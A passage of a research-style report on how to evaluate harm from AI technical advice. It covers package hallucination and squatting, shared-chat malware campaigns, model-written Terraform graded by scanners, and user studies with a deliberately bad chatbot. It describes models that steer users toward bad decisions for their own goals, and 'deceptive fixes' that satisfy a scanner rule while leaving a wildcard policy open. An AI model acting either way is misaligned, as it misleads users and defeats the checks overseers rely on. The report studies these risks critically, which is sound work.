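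In a second case, a commercial storage system accepted only lowercase letters in a certain name. Several customers used capitals, and one of these mistakes took more than 75 rounds of communication to diagnose. Since the system could reject a capital letter, it could also have shown an error message identifying the letter as the problem, although customers could in principle have learned the rule from two documents that explained it.

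To find out how common such weaknesses are, Xu and colleagues built SPEX, a tool that infers the rules for each setting from the source code. For example, if the code changes any value below 4 to 4 and any value above 255 to 255, SPEX infers that the valid range is 4 to 255. It found about 3,800 rules in seven systems. The researchers then tested the systems with settings that broke these rules, and exposed 743 weaknesses that led to crashes, hangs and other misbehaviour. Developers had confirmed or fixed 364 of these weaknesses by the time the paper appeared, so many developers evidently accepted that the software was at fault.

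Research on cloud services also finds causes of misconfiguration beyond the individual user. An analysis published by the Internet Society, covering more than 251,000 Stack Overflow posts about security and privacy, traces configuration difficulties to technical errors, poor usability and insufficient support.

The case against blaming users is strongest for settings that a program can check. It is weaker for permissions. A program can't determine that a student volunteer should see this year's applications but not the financial records, because both are ordinary files and access to either is a valid setting. A person has to make that decision, but developers can make it easier by having the software identify the rule that blocked a request and list what a change would make accessible, which is roughly what Multiview did.

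The findings of Xu and colleagues suggest that a program's design affects how much damage bad advice can do, though their study did not cover advice. If someone had followed an AI agent's advice to set 32 listener threads, OpenLDAP would have crashed, while a better-designed program would have rejected the number and explained the limit. A test of advice on one program may therefore be a poor guide to how much damage the same kind of mistake would do on another.

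### Wrong settings that appear to work

Some configuration errors do no visible damage until something else happens. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, call these latent errors. They are especially likely in settings that control how a system handles failures, because the software does not need those settings to start and often does not check them at startup. The error can then get past administrators and their tests and spread to many live machines, where the protection does not work when a failure occurs.

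Other errors do damage immediately but produce no warning. At the portal that Oppenheimer and colleagues studied, an operator set up an email server without a program that looked up usernames, not realising that the server depended on it. The server then silently discarded the newsgroup messages it was supposed to check and pass on. Staff learned of the problem because users noticed their messages were missing. A test that posted a message and checked whether it appeared would have found the fault sooner.

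None of these researchers examined advice from AI, so the implications for testing it are inferences. The most direct is that asking the person whether the advice worked is not enough. An employee who regains access to a file will report success whether the agent recommended a narrow permission or recommended opening the file to the whole company. A final-state check will also miss the difference if it only confirms that the requested access works. Testers also have to try requests that the system should still refuse.

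An inspection right after the change can find an overly broad permission if someone has defined who should have access. It may miss a backup that will not run or a spare server that will not take over, unless evaluators read those settings directly or deliberately cause a failure. Evaluators should also record which software version the advice was for.

The human results make a bad outcome harder to interpret. If people with an AI agent did as badly on the Multiview tasks as the participants without the report, the agent would have neither helped nor made matters worse. But the 44 percent figure cannot serve as a baseline for other tasks, because it comes from five access problems, and the share of insecure fixes ranged from none in the easiest to 70 percent in the hardest.

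## Threat models: what makes the advice harmful

A badly configured system is equally exposed whether its owner followed a model's mistaken advice or an attacker's instructions, but the two cases need different tests. Evaluators therefore need a threat model, which is a description of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and who would be harmed.

*ADEPTS*, a framework for designing agents by D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) at Meta, separates three causes of harm: misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the agent, and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions where the agent will read them. Each cause has a level for indirect harm, which can include harm caused through advice. For example, a search agent should filter out results that could mislead users into unsafe practices.

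These three causes are too few for advice that a person carries out. Misbehaviour covers both an agent's incompetence and what it does on its own initiative, but mistakes and deliberate deception need different tests. Advice can also be correct in general but dangerous for the person who receives it. The table therefore lists five threat models.

| Cause | Who is misled | Who suffers the harm | What the executor knows |
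|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error: the model relies on a stale source or an invented fact | The executor | The executor, their employer or the system's users | Perhaps that the advice comes from an AI, but not that it is wrong |
| Unsuitable advice: correct in general, unsafe for this person | The executor, if they assume that the advice fits their case | Usually the executor | Their own circumstances, but often not the technical side effects |
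| Tampering: an outsider alters the assistant or its sources | The executor, and sometimes the AI system too | The executor or their employer | Nothing about the outsider |
| Steering: the model itself pushes people towards bad decisions | The executor | The executor, their employer or others | Nothing about the model's aim |
| Misuse: the executor wants the harm | Nobody, unless the executor hides the purpose from the AI | Someone else | The purpose and the likely harm |

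### Honest errors and invented packages

Models can repeat outdated information, as the tool at Amazon did with the old wiki page. *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, an NYU summary of two studies, reports that outdated guidance was also a recurring problem when experts assessed answers to 900 everyday security questions.

Models also invent facts. The best-measured example is code that uses nonexistent packages. Packages are ready-made software components that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models by having them write 576,000 code samples and checking which of the packages in the code existed. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages from commercial models and 21.7 percent from open-source models did not exist.

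A package name invented by a model does little damage at first, because there is nothing to install. But if an attacker finds the name and publishes malicious software under it, the next person who follows the same advice installs the attacker's code, even if they first check that the package exists. The attack works only if models invent the same names repeatedly, and they often do. When researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, 43 percent of the names came back in all ten attempts, according to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025).

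Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same sets of prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of their package references were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024, and 104 invented names came up in all five models' output. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1 percent, and at least one of those packages carried malware. The purpose of most of the other registered packages is unknown, because Churilov did not inspect their contents and defenders sometimes reserve such names too. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

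How often people install these packages is much less clear. Spracklen and colleagues assume that users install whatever the model recommends without checking it properly. In support, they cite an experiment in which Lanyado published a package under an invented name and people downloaded it. But a download count does not show how many of those people were following an AI's advice, or how many others received the same advice and ignored it.

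To estimate how often honest errors reach people, a test needs an unmodified assistant and ordinary requests in realistic proportions. The choice of requests makes a large difference. Across Churilov's five models, the error rate was 2.3 and 3.1 percent on two sets of questions from the programmers' site Stack Overflow, but 4.8 and 5.4 percent on two sets of prompts written by a language model. The denominator also matters. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package reference but the lowest per response, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5 percent of the prompts.

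Evaluators also have to check advice against the facts when the model gave it. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper relied on old package lists and counted some real packages as invented. The largest group of false alarms came from packages that are installed under one name and used in code under another. Correcting these mistakes lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth. Churilov also left out agents that can look up a name before recommending it, so the rates may be too high for those agents.

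### Advice that is unsafe for one person

Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues studied unsuitable advice in cases of technology-facilitated abuse, in which someone uses phones, accounts or other technology to monitor, harass or control a partner. Changing a password or leaving a shared phone plan is normally sensible, but an abuser who notices the lost access may escalate the abuse or delete evidence of it.

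*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) rated 268 answers to questions collected from research papers, Reddit and Quora. The answers came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors of abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Each answer was rated for accuracy, completeness and whether following it could endanger the survivor. The share of answers rated unsafe to follow ranged from 54 percent for GPT-4o to 74 percent for Aimee.

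The safety problems were mostly missing warnings. The researchers noted 80 times that an answer didn't mention that changes could lead to escalation, and 88 times that it didn't warn against alerting the abuser while collecting evidence. The models also recommended securing the home Wi-Fi 19 times when the abuser evidently lived there.

Other answers were simply wrong. For instance, the models sometimes recommended a VPN, a service that hides a user's network address, to counter spyware already on the phone. This is an honest error, and the advice would be bad for anyone. Rating accuracy and safety separately, as Prakash and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two threat models.

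The person asking may see a danger that the model misses. In a survey, 114 survivors rated how confident they would feel following the answers and how difficult that would be. They mentioned fear of escalation 72 times in their comments. One participant wrote that getting a separate phone plan could lead to an argument because the spouse was paying the bills.

Confidence was a poor guide to safety. Participants gave Aimee the highest average rating for confidence, 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 3, although the experts had rated its answers unsafe most often. Participants' ratings also did not differ significantly between answers the experts considered perfect and the rest, but this comparison is weak because only 22 answers were perfect. Nobody had to carry out the advice, so the survey measured what people expected to be able to do rather than what they could do.

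A test of unsuitable advice should keep the technical question fixed and vary the person's circumstances and how much the model knows about them. Prakash and colleagues varied neither. They told GPT-4o that the user was a victim of abuse and that safety came first, because the general-purpose models had often neglected safety in early trials with simpler prompts. Their results don't show what happens when a survivor asks about a shared phone plan without mentioning the abuse. Each model also gave only one answer and the conversation ended there, although asking the survivor who controls the account could help. The models were old by the time the paper appeared in 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

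The same problem can arise in a company. For example, the hardening rule that stopped employees from shutting down their workstations was reasonable for servers. NYU proposes a question that suits both settings: "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?"

### Tampering with AI answers and shared chats

Attackers have already used AI answers to get people to infect their own computers. In December 2025 the security company Huntress investigated an infected Mac whose owner had searched Google for a way to free up disk space. *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes how one of the top results was a conversation on the real ChatGPT site, which an attacker had created and shared. The conversation presented a command as a safe way to clean up the system. When the owner ran it, the command installed malware that stole the owner's password and took full control of the machine. Huntress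 found a similar conversation on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

ChatGPT may not have written the harmful instructions. In IT Brew's *With shared AI chats malware masquerades as help* (2025), a Huntress researcher said the attackers might have made the chat display text from elsewhere as if the AI had produced it. If so, a more careful model would not have protected the user.

Attackers later used shared conversations on claude.ai in the same way, according to *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, by the security company Trend Micro. Between April and June 2026, they bought Google ads aimed mainly at people looking for AI programming tools. The ads led at first to fake download pages and, from May, to shared chats, some of which posed as Apple Support and told readers to paste a command. Trend Micro reports more than 2,000 victims, but its detailed figures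 measure traffic to the pages, not how many people ran a command. Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the chats after Trend Micro reported them.

In a February 2026 case, Bing's AI answer recommended malware to a user searching for a Windows version of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. The answer linked to a fake installer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the user downloaded and ran it, according to Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!*. The attackers apparently didn't need to break into Bing, since Huntress concluded that putting the malware on GitHub was enough to get it recommended. The attackers planted a false source first and the AI system then repeated it, whereas the attack on invented packages begins with a mistake by the model that an attacker then exploits.

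Attackers can also set up their own assistant. In autumn 2026, Huntress found a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured and published) called "Plus 5.6". It sent people to a fake security check that tricked them into running a malicious Windows command, according to *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing malware* (Keverenge, 2026).

In all these cases the attackers needed a person to act. Huntress notes that the Mac's built-in check on downloaded applications does not inspect commands that users paste. The company also argues that people trusted the instructions because they appeared on a familiar AI site and looked like a normal answer. That is plausible, but the investigation did not compare the shared chat with the same text on an ordinary website, so it cannot show how much the AI's name increased their trust.

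Testing for tampering requires a compromised assistant or source. Evaluators should keep the request the same and switch the tampering on and off, as Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) did in effect when they replaced a sound chatbot with an adversarial one partway through an experiment. For shared chats, evaluators should vary where the text appears, because the model may have had no part in writing it. Both designs measure what happens after an attack succeeds, but not how often attacks succeed, because the evaluators decide how often to tamper. However, a large test with ordinary requests might not include any planted sources.

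### Models that steer people towards bad decisions

A model could also give bad advice on purpose, without an attacker or a malicious user. For example, it might recommend an overly broad permission because the wider access would help it reach a goal of its own. AI developers have tested whether models instructed to mislead people can push them towards bad decisions without arousing suspicion.

Evaluators cannot tell from the advice alone whether a model is steering someone, because an honest mistake could produce the same words. They would first have to establish that the model can answer the question correctly. They could then ask the same question in scenarios where bad advice would serve the model's goal and in scenarios where it would not. If the answers were worse only when bad advice served the goal, steering would be a more likely explanation than ignorance. Instructing the model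 to mislead is simpler, but it tests only whether the model can mislead, not whether it would do so without the instruction.

### When the executor wants the harm

Some people who ask for technical advice intend to use it against someone else. Prakash and colleagues selected 193 questions, 54 of which seemed to come from would-be abusers, such as people looking for spyware that works on a particular phone. All four models gave help that a perpetrator could use. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of these questions, though the researchers appear to have rated only six of them for these two chatbots.

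The abuser carrying out the advice knows what it is for, so better information or clearer warnings would not stop them. The victim is someone else, often a partner whose phone the abuser can pick up. If the abuser invents an innocent reason for asking, the AI system may be the only one misled. Prakash and colleagues point out that stalking software and parental controls can do much the same things, and that models often recommend parental controls as if they were always legitimate.

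An accurate, complete answer scores well in a test of honest error, but in a test of misuse it counts against the model because it makes the harm easier to carry out. A misuse test should therefore hold the technical question fixed, vary the evidence about the user's purpose, and include people with a legitimate need for the same information. One survivor in the study asked how an ex-partner who owned the phone plan could see details of calls and texts. The answer could help a survivor avoid surveillance or help an abuser begin it, and a model that refused everyone would fail the survivor.

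A harmful answer may add little risk if the user could easily have found the same instructions elsewhere. Measuring the AI's contribution requires comparing its users with people who attempt the task without it, as trials of AI help for novices do.

### Carrying out advice and approving an action

Someone who carries out an agent's advice has to find the setting or enter the command, and at each step they may notice a problem, give up or make a mistake of their own. Someone who approves an agent's request to act makes only one decision, and may face many requests in a row and get used to agreeing. The share of people who follow bad advice may therefore differ from the share who would approve the same change.

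The difference is smallest when the advice is a single command to copy. The Mac user Huntress describes did little more than paste a line of text, which takes hardly more effort than clicking "approve". Changing a firewall setting by hand takes several steps. Because the effort varies this much, evaluators should record how much of the work participants did themselves.

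## Scoring the advice and the configurations that models write

The simplest way to test AI advice is to grade it before anyone follows it. Experts have rated models' written answers to security questions, and researchers have used programs called scanners to check model-written configuration files for dangerous settings. Because nobody has to carry out the advice, researchers can cover hundreds of questions or files, but grading measures only the first of the five steps from advice to harm.

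### Expert ratings of security answers

*Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024) rated answers to 900 questions about everyday computer security, such as how to remove malware or set up an authenticator app. Most of the questions came from the help pages of government agencies, security companies and other trusted organisations. Five researchers divided up the answers and compared each one with official guidance. They rated its accuracy, thoroughness (whether it included all the necessary information), relevance and directness (whether it began by responding to the question).

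OpenAI's GPT-4 answered all 900 questions. Of its answers, 73 percent were fully accurate, 68 percent thorough, 98 percent relevant and 83 percent direct. Only 415 met all four criteria. The researchers rated Llama 3 and Gemini only on 172 questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly, so the study gives no overall score for those two models. It does show that they made the same kinds of mistakes.

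The most common mistake, which the researchers noted 169 times, was giving wrong or incomplete steps for using a program's menus. Gemini's instructions for Safari included opening "Preferences", an item that was no longer in the browser's menu. GPT-4 did worse on how-to questions than on questions about facts or concepts. Only 69 percent of its how-to answers were fully accurate, and 57 percent were thorough.

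In 65 responses, the models gave password advice that newer research has made outdated, such as telling users to mix character types and change their passwords regularly. The American standards agency NIST no longer supports either practice. When users asked why apps need permissions, all three models left out the risks of granting them. All three also recommended making a backup before removing malware, which could copy the infected files.

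These mistakes would affect the person following the advice in different ways. A missing menu item stops them or sends them looking elsewhere, while a backup of infected files could bring the malware back. The accuracy rating does not distinguish between these outcomes. The later abuse study addressed this by also rating whether an answer was safe to follow.

The percentages are mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced all three and many current assistants can look up documentation before they answer. Looking it up should help with renamed menus and revised guidelines, but only if the documentation is current, and Amazon's wiki page was out of date.

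### How a scanner checks a configuration file

Rating the GPT-4 answers took six months. Software can rate advice much faster when the advice is infrastructure as code, meaning files that define a cloud system's servers, storage, networks and access rules. An engineer runs a program such as Terraform, which reads the files and creates what they describe. When a model wrote the files, the engineer is a human executor.

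A static scanner reads such a file without running it and compares the settings with a list of rules. One widely used scanner is Checkov. The following made-up Terraform file breaks several of its rules:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "example-reports"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_acl" "reports" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  acl    = "public-read"
}

resource "aws_iam_policy" "helper" {
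  policy = jsonencode({
    Version   = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{ Effect = "Allow", Action = "*", Resource = "*" }]
  })
}
```

The first block creates a bucket, a container for files in Amazon's cloud. The second lets anyone on the internet read it. The third defines an access policy in which the asterisks stand for "everything", so whoever receives it can do anything to any resource in the account.

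Checkov's rule CKV_AWS_20 prohibits buckets that allow public reading, so the value "public-read" breaks it. CKV_AWS_62 prohibits policies that grant full administrative rights, and CKV_AWS_63 prohibits an asterisk in the list of permitted actions. The scanner should also report that the bucket keeps no access log and no old versions of its files. Each broken rule counts as one finding, although a missing log exposes nothing by itself.

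### Pass rates for Terraform files written by models

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, asked seven models to write Terraform files for 17 tasks involving storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks. Each task had six prompts, which covered three levels of security detail with and without an example of a secure file. Every model answered each prompt five times, which gave 510 files per model and 3,570 in total.

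Terraform's validation command first checked whether each file was well formed. Only valid files went on to two scanners, Checkov and Trivy. A file passed Checkov if it broke none of that scanner's rules for Amazon's cloud, and it passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium severity or above.

The table shows the share of all files that were valid and the scanners' pass rates for prompts with detailed security instructions. The pass rates cover only cases where a model produced a valid file at all three levels of detail.

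| Model | Valid files | Passed Checkov | Passed Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48.8% | 0% | 7.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 25.9% | 7.1% (1 file) | 7.1% (1 file) |
| Magicoder 7B | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |

Valid files were often insecure by these standards. WizardCoder wrote valid files almost as often as Gemini did, but none of its valid files passed Checkov. An engineer who only checks that Terraform accepts a file would therefore learn little about its security.

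The detailed prompts named the scanners' rules and the settings they required, which few people would do when asking for help. The prompts that did not mention security are closer to an ordinary request. With those, no file from the three large models in this comparison passed Checkov, and only 11 passed Trivy. More detail did not always help. GPT-5.4 had 51 Trivy passes with general security guidelines but 24 with detailed ones. Vargas and colleagues say this is because it attempted more complicated designs that Trivy could not resolve.

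The files are less insecure than their low Checkov pass rates suggest. The two rules they broke most often require a bucket to send event notifications (583 failures) and to keep a copy in a second region (534). Both features can be useful, but leaving them out doesn't expose a bucket to the public. Trivy's threshold leaves out minor findings, which helps explain why Claude Opus 4 passed Trivy so much more often than Checkov.

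Models could also use the scanners' reports to correct their files. In the first round, 17.7 percent of GPT-5.4's valid files passed Trivy. After the researchers gave the model the findings and asked for a new version, 61.4 percent of the valid revisions passed. The two groups differ because the second excludes files that had already passed both scanners, but the improvement is large. It suggests that organisations could remove many of these problems by scanning files before applying them, whoever wrote them.

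### A human baseline for configuration files

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran the same scanners on files written by models and files written by people, because pass rates for models alone cannot show whether an engineer would have done better without AI. The benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, was released in August 2026 and has 100 tasks, 60 simple and 40 complex. Shaw gave the tasks to nine models from six companies, some in more than one reasoning mode, and the resulting 12 setups produced 1,196 files. The human baseline consists of 634 files from three public repositories. Shaw scanned both sets with Checkov, Trivy and KICS, using identical settings.

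Longer files give scanners more to flag, so Shaw measured density, the number of findings divided by the number of resources the file declares, such as buckets, servers and access policies. Density still depends on file size, averaging 4.51 in human files with a single resource and 1.10 in those with 20 or more. The models' files declared about three resources for simple tasks and about 50 for complex ones, compared with 5.31 in the average human file. Comparing the overall averages would therefore have confused differences in size with differences in security.

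Shaw instead compared files of similar size. Overall, the models' files had 3.5 times the density of the human files, and the ratio for each of the 12 configurations was between 3.21 and 3.87. The ratio was highest, at 4.9, for files with one resource. It was lowest, at 1.4, for files with 20 or more resources, where the difference could be due to chance, and about 2 for most sizes in between.

People may check small files least. Shaw suggests that reviewers concentrate on large designs because a few lines defining a bucket look obviously correct. This is plausible, but the benchmark did not measure how carefully people review either one.

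Letting a model reason for longer made a modest difference. On simple tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 13.2 percent fewer findings per resource with extended thinking on. Instructing it to work step by step had no significant effect.

### How far the human comparison can be trusted

By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 tasks asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote logins. A model gets a finding for following those instructions. An earlier version of the paper described the tasks as neutral, and Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, found the mistake by examining the published data.

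Even without the tasks that requested insecure settings, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human density. But some of the remaining tasks explicitly requested protection, and only 15 described a function without mentioning security. For those 15, the ratio was 4.01 by Shaw's classification and 2.50 by Chauhan's. Too few files remain to settle which ratio is more accurate, so the benchmark cannot show how insecure the models' files are when nobody mentions security.

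The human files are also an imperfect comparison, because their authors were working on different tasks and many of the files are curated examples rather than files from live systems. Shaw does not claim to know whether such examples are cleaner than everyday work because someone polished them for publication, or less secure because the author kept them short.

Some of the models' files used CloudFormation or Kubernetes instead of Terraform, and in these the software found only about one resource per file. Shaw warns that it missed resources and so inflated the densities. Files with one counted resource fall into the smallest size group, where the gap was largest, so the figure of 4.9 is probably too high.

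The counts for Terraform are more reliable. Terraform files averaged 4.60 findings per resource when models wrote them and 2.75 when people did, a ratio of about 1.7. This comparison doesn't match files by size, but the models' files were about ten times as large on average. Larger files tend to have fewer findings per resource, so matching would probably widen the gap. The direction of the difference therefore seems more reliable than the ratio.

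These results support Meta's literal claim that a human could also have given the bad advice, because human-written files broke many rules too. But that claim is a defence only if AI advice is no worse than the human advice it replaces, and the evidence suggests that AI-written configuration files are worse than human ones. This doesn't show whether the agent's advice at Meta was worse than a human's would have been, because that advice was a forum answer. In a closer comparison, engineers would answer the same questions as the agent under the same time pressure, and the same reviewers would grade both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them.

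### Repairs that satisfy the scanner but leave the problem

A model asked to clear a scanner's finding may change the text that triggered the rule and leave the danger in place. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) looked for such cases by giving three older models Terraform files, each with one Checkov finding, and asking for a minimal repair. Each model produced 96 repairs, 28 for files in which the researchers had planted a defect and 68 for files from real projects.

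The researchers then checked whether the finding was gone, whether the file passed every other Checkov rule, and whether Terraform accepted the file and could produce a plan (a list of the changes it would make). Where they could compare plans from before and after the repair, human reviewers judged whether the repair had solved the underlying problem.

For the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83.3 percent of repairs removed the finding, but only 10.4 percent produced a file that passed the full scan. The second figure is a poor measure of repair quality because the prompt instructed the model to fix only that finding and leave unrelated parts alone, so any other findings already in the file would normally remain.

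The human review is more relevant. All 23 repairs of planted defects that reached the reviewers were genuine, but 10 of the 14 that reached them from real projects had removed the finding without solving the problem. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 9 and 8 out of 14. Alsaid and colleagues call these "deceptive fixes", although they found no evidence that a model had evaded a rule on purpose. In their typical example, the model moved the asterisk in an access policy to a position the rule did not check, so the policy still granted access to everything.

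This account is doubtful. Nine of Gemini's ten cases involve a single rule, CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a check for asterisks in access policies. Vargas and colleagues say it checks that a private network logs its traffic. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* describes rule APPSEC2_AWS_11 in the same way. The company maintains Checkov, and the matching number suggests that the two rules are the same. If they are, moving an asterisk could not have cleared the finding, so the nine cases cannot have happened as described.

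The rate of 10 out of 14 was also unstable, so it is not a usable estimate of how often models make deceptive fixes. Terraform could not produce a plan for many of the real files because they lacked parts it needed. When the researchers supplied those parts, the reviewers judged 28 of 31 repairs to be genuine, three to be failures and none to be deceptive.

The risk remains in principle, because a rule can check how a policy is written without checking what it allows. In the example file above, a model could replace the asterisk in the list of actions with a long list naming every action in each service. The policy would then pass the rule against a lone asterisk while allowing nearly as much as before, though other rules might catch the list. Comparing what each account can do before and after the repair is a more dependable test, and Alsaid and colleagues recommend using a policy simulator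 to do this.

### The gap between a finding and an incident

A finding means only that a file departs from a rule. Shaw notes that the scanners did not establish whether an attacker could exploit any of the problems. Trivy and KICS rated about 18 percent of their findings in the models' files as high or critical in severity, and half as low or informational. The density measure counts all findings equally, so 3.5 times as many findings need not mean 3.5 times as many break-ins or outages.

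Even the open bucket in the example might be harmless. If it holds the pages of a public website, anyone is supposed to be able to read it. Amazon's cloud also has a setting that overrides public access rules on buckets, so the reports might stay private even though the file makes the bucket public. An engineer might also notice the words "public-read" and never apply the file.

The opposite mistake, in which a scanner finds nothing in a file that is wrong for the organisation using it, is harder to count. In the Multiview experiment, for example, one change gave a student volunteer the role of admissions officer. Written as code, that change would add a named person to a named group, as secure files often do, so nothing in the code would trigger a finding.

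Experts can account for an organisation's circumstances, but they need to know those circumstances and agree on what they imply. Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners to rate a sample of the benchmark's tasks, and their agreement on whether a task tested a meaningful security decision was barely better than chance. The researchers who rated GPT-4's answers agreed much more often, helped by detailed written criteria and official guidance to check the answers against. Official guidance can show how to set up an authenticator app, but not who in a particular company should be able to open a particular folder, so evaluators would have to write that down before grading advice about it.

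Scanners also need a file to read, but much everyday technical advice is to open a menu and change a setting by hand. Checkov can't check those instructions unless someone translates them into code.

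## Measuring whether people follow the advice

Bad advice causes harm only if someone follows it, so evaluators also have to measure whether people do. They cannot do that by testing the AI system alone. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, points out that a system's influence also depends on who its users are, how long they use it and in what context. Gausen, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, considers randomised trials with human participants the best way to measure this influence.

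### The Windows setup experiment

The closest published test to the incidents at Meta and Amazon is an experiment by Lit and colleagues at the universities of Waterloo and Guelph in Canada. Each of the 15 participants played a new remote employee with a laptop that had not been set up. The laptop was a virtual machine, a simulated Windows computer shown on screen next to a chatbot. With the chatbot's help, participants had to choose a password, set up antivirus software, configure the firewall, decide whether to encrypt the drive and set the automatic screen lock.

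The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two, to imitate a tampered assistant. Participants did the tasks in five different orders, so each task came with bad advice for some participants and sound advice for others.

Participants believed they were testing how useful a new security chatbot was. If they had known the study was about trust, they would have had a reason to check every answer. At the end, the researchers revealed the deception and asked participants to sign the real consent form. Anyone could still withdraw, have their data deleted and keep the full $45 payment. The researchers also presented the correct advice for each task, which was necessary because participants might otherwise have applied the bad advice to their own computers.

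The researchers kept three records. Their web page stored each conversation, Windows' built-in Steps Recorder logged what participants did on the virtual machine, and participants reported in a questionnaire after each task whether they had completed it and how trustworthy the instructions were. With these records, the researchers could compare what the chatbot advised, what the person did and what the person believed they had done. But they looked at the machine logs only when they needed to verify something, and they lost three participants' logs to technical faults and a power cut, so some of the results rest on what participants wrote.

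Eight participants followed all of the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. Since everyone received bad advice on two tasks, these figures imply that people followed it on 20 tasks out of 30, but elsewhere the paper reports 16. The lower count may leave out tasks that participants said they had not finished, but the researchers do not explain the difference. Participants therefore followed the bad advice on between 53 and 67 percent of tasks.

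The table shows the results by task. The third column gives the number of participants the researchers classified as trusting or distrusting the chatbot when its advice was bad. It is missing two of the 30 cases.

| Task | Bad advice | Trusted / distrusted | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 / 3 | Most chose short passwords, names or single words |
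| Firewall | Open two network ports to incoming traffic | 3 / 3 | Some followed the advice despite doubting it |
| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 / 2 | Most accepted the idea of extra layers of protection |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 / 4 | Most disregarded the advice, but two left the whole drive unencrypted |
| Screen lock | Switch it off or set the longest delay | 1 / 5 | Most objected, but at least one person switched it off |

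People resisted the advice most when they could see the danger for themselves. They can easily picture a stranger reading an unlocked screen, but they need some technical knowledge to see why two antivirus programs might be worse than one. One participant called running several antivirus programs "a smart move". The password results fit this explanation less well, because most people have heard that short passwords are weak. Lit and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's claim that long passwords were an outdated requirement sounded plausible to people used to websites with different rules.

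### Acting on advice without trusting it

Several participants followed the chatbot's advice even though they doubted it. One wrote, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions", and added that they had little confidence in the result. Another distrusted the password advice because the chatbot couldn't give a good reason for it, but still made a password from the names of a person and a pet.

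The totals show the same pattern. The researchers classified participants as trusting the chatbot in 34 of 42 cases (81 percent) when its advice was sound, but in only 11 of 28 (39 percent) when it was bad. Yet participants reported completing about the same share of tasks in both phases, 34 of 46 with sound advice and 22 of 30 with bad advice. (These counts add up to 76, but 15 people doing five tasks each makes 75, so at least one count is wrong.) Completing a task does not always mean following the advice, because some people ignored the chatbot and chose a safe setting themselves. Still, the similar rates suggest that doubt seldom made participants stop.

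The trust figures also have a flaw. When someone gave the middle rating of three out of five, the researchers used that person's comments and actions to decide whether to count them as trusting. The classification therefore depends partly on the behaviour it might otherwise help explain.

Participants also seemed to trust the chatbot's advice more when its directions to a setting were correct, and less when a button was not where it said. One person's rating rose from two to three after the chatbot recommended switching off the screen lock, apparently because it gave accurate directions to the right menu. Accurate directions are a poor test of security advice, since an agent can direct someone to the right permission and still recommend the wrong value. The wrong menu steps common in older models' answers may also sometimes have protected users by making them suspicious.

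The experiment produced some evidence on honest errors because the chatbot that was meant to give sound advice sometimes made mistakes that the researchers had not planned, such as recommending a screen lock delay of 30 minutes. One participant thought this was a bit of a risk but accepted it as the general recommendation, while another dismissed a suggested 45 minutes as absurd. Some people also created risky firewall rules by copying port numbers that the chatbot had given as examples.

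### Why the rate may not apply at work

Fifteen people are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if they were a random sample of computer users, the true share who would follow all of the bad advice could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 75 percent. The researchers also excluded security professionals. Four participants worked in software, but the others included students, a cashier and a nurse, who may have had less reason than an engineer at Meta to question a firewall rule.

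Two features of the design probably made participants more likely to follow the advice. Participants had no internet access, whereas an engineer can usually consult documentation or a colleague. Every task description also told participants to ask the chatbot and to finish with a setup "based on the advice" it gave, so following the chatbot meant following the researchers' instructions. Lit and colleagues acknowledge that people may have felt they had to complete the tasks, and argue that an employee whose company provides a chatbot is in a similar position. The comparison is fair for some workplaces, but few employers tell staff to base a particular setting on a chatbot's answer.

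Participants may also have followed the advice less often because the chatbot used Llama 3.2, a weak model by current standards, which sometimes contradicted itself or failed to justify its advice when they asked for reasons. Justifications seem to matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice from an AI system that justified it badly. A current model could defend the same bad password rule much more fluently.

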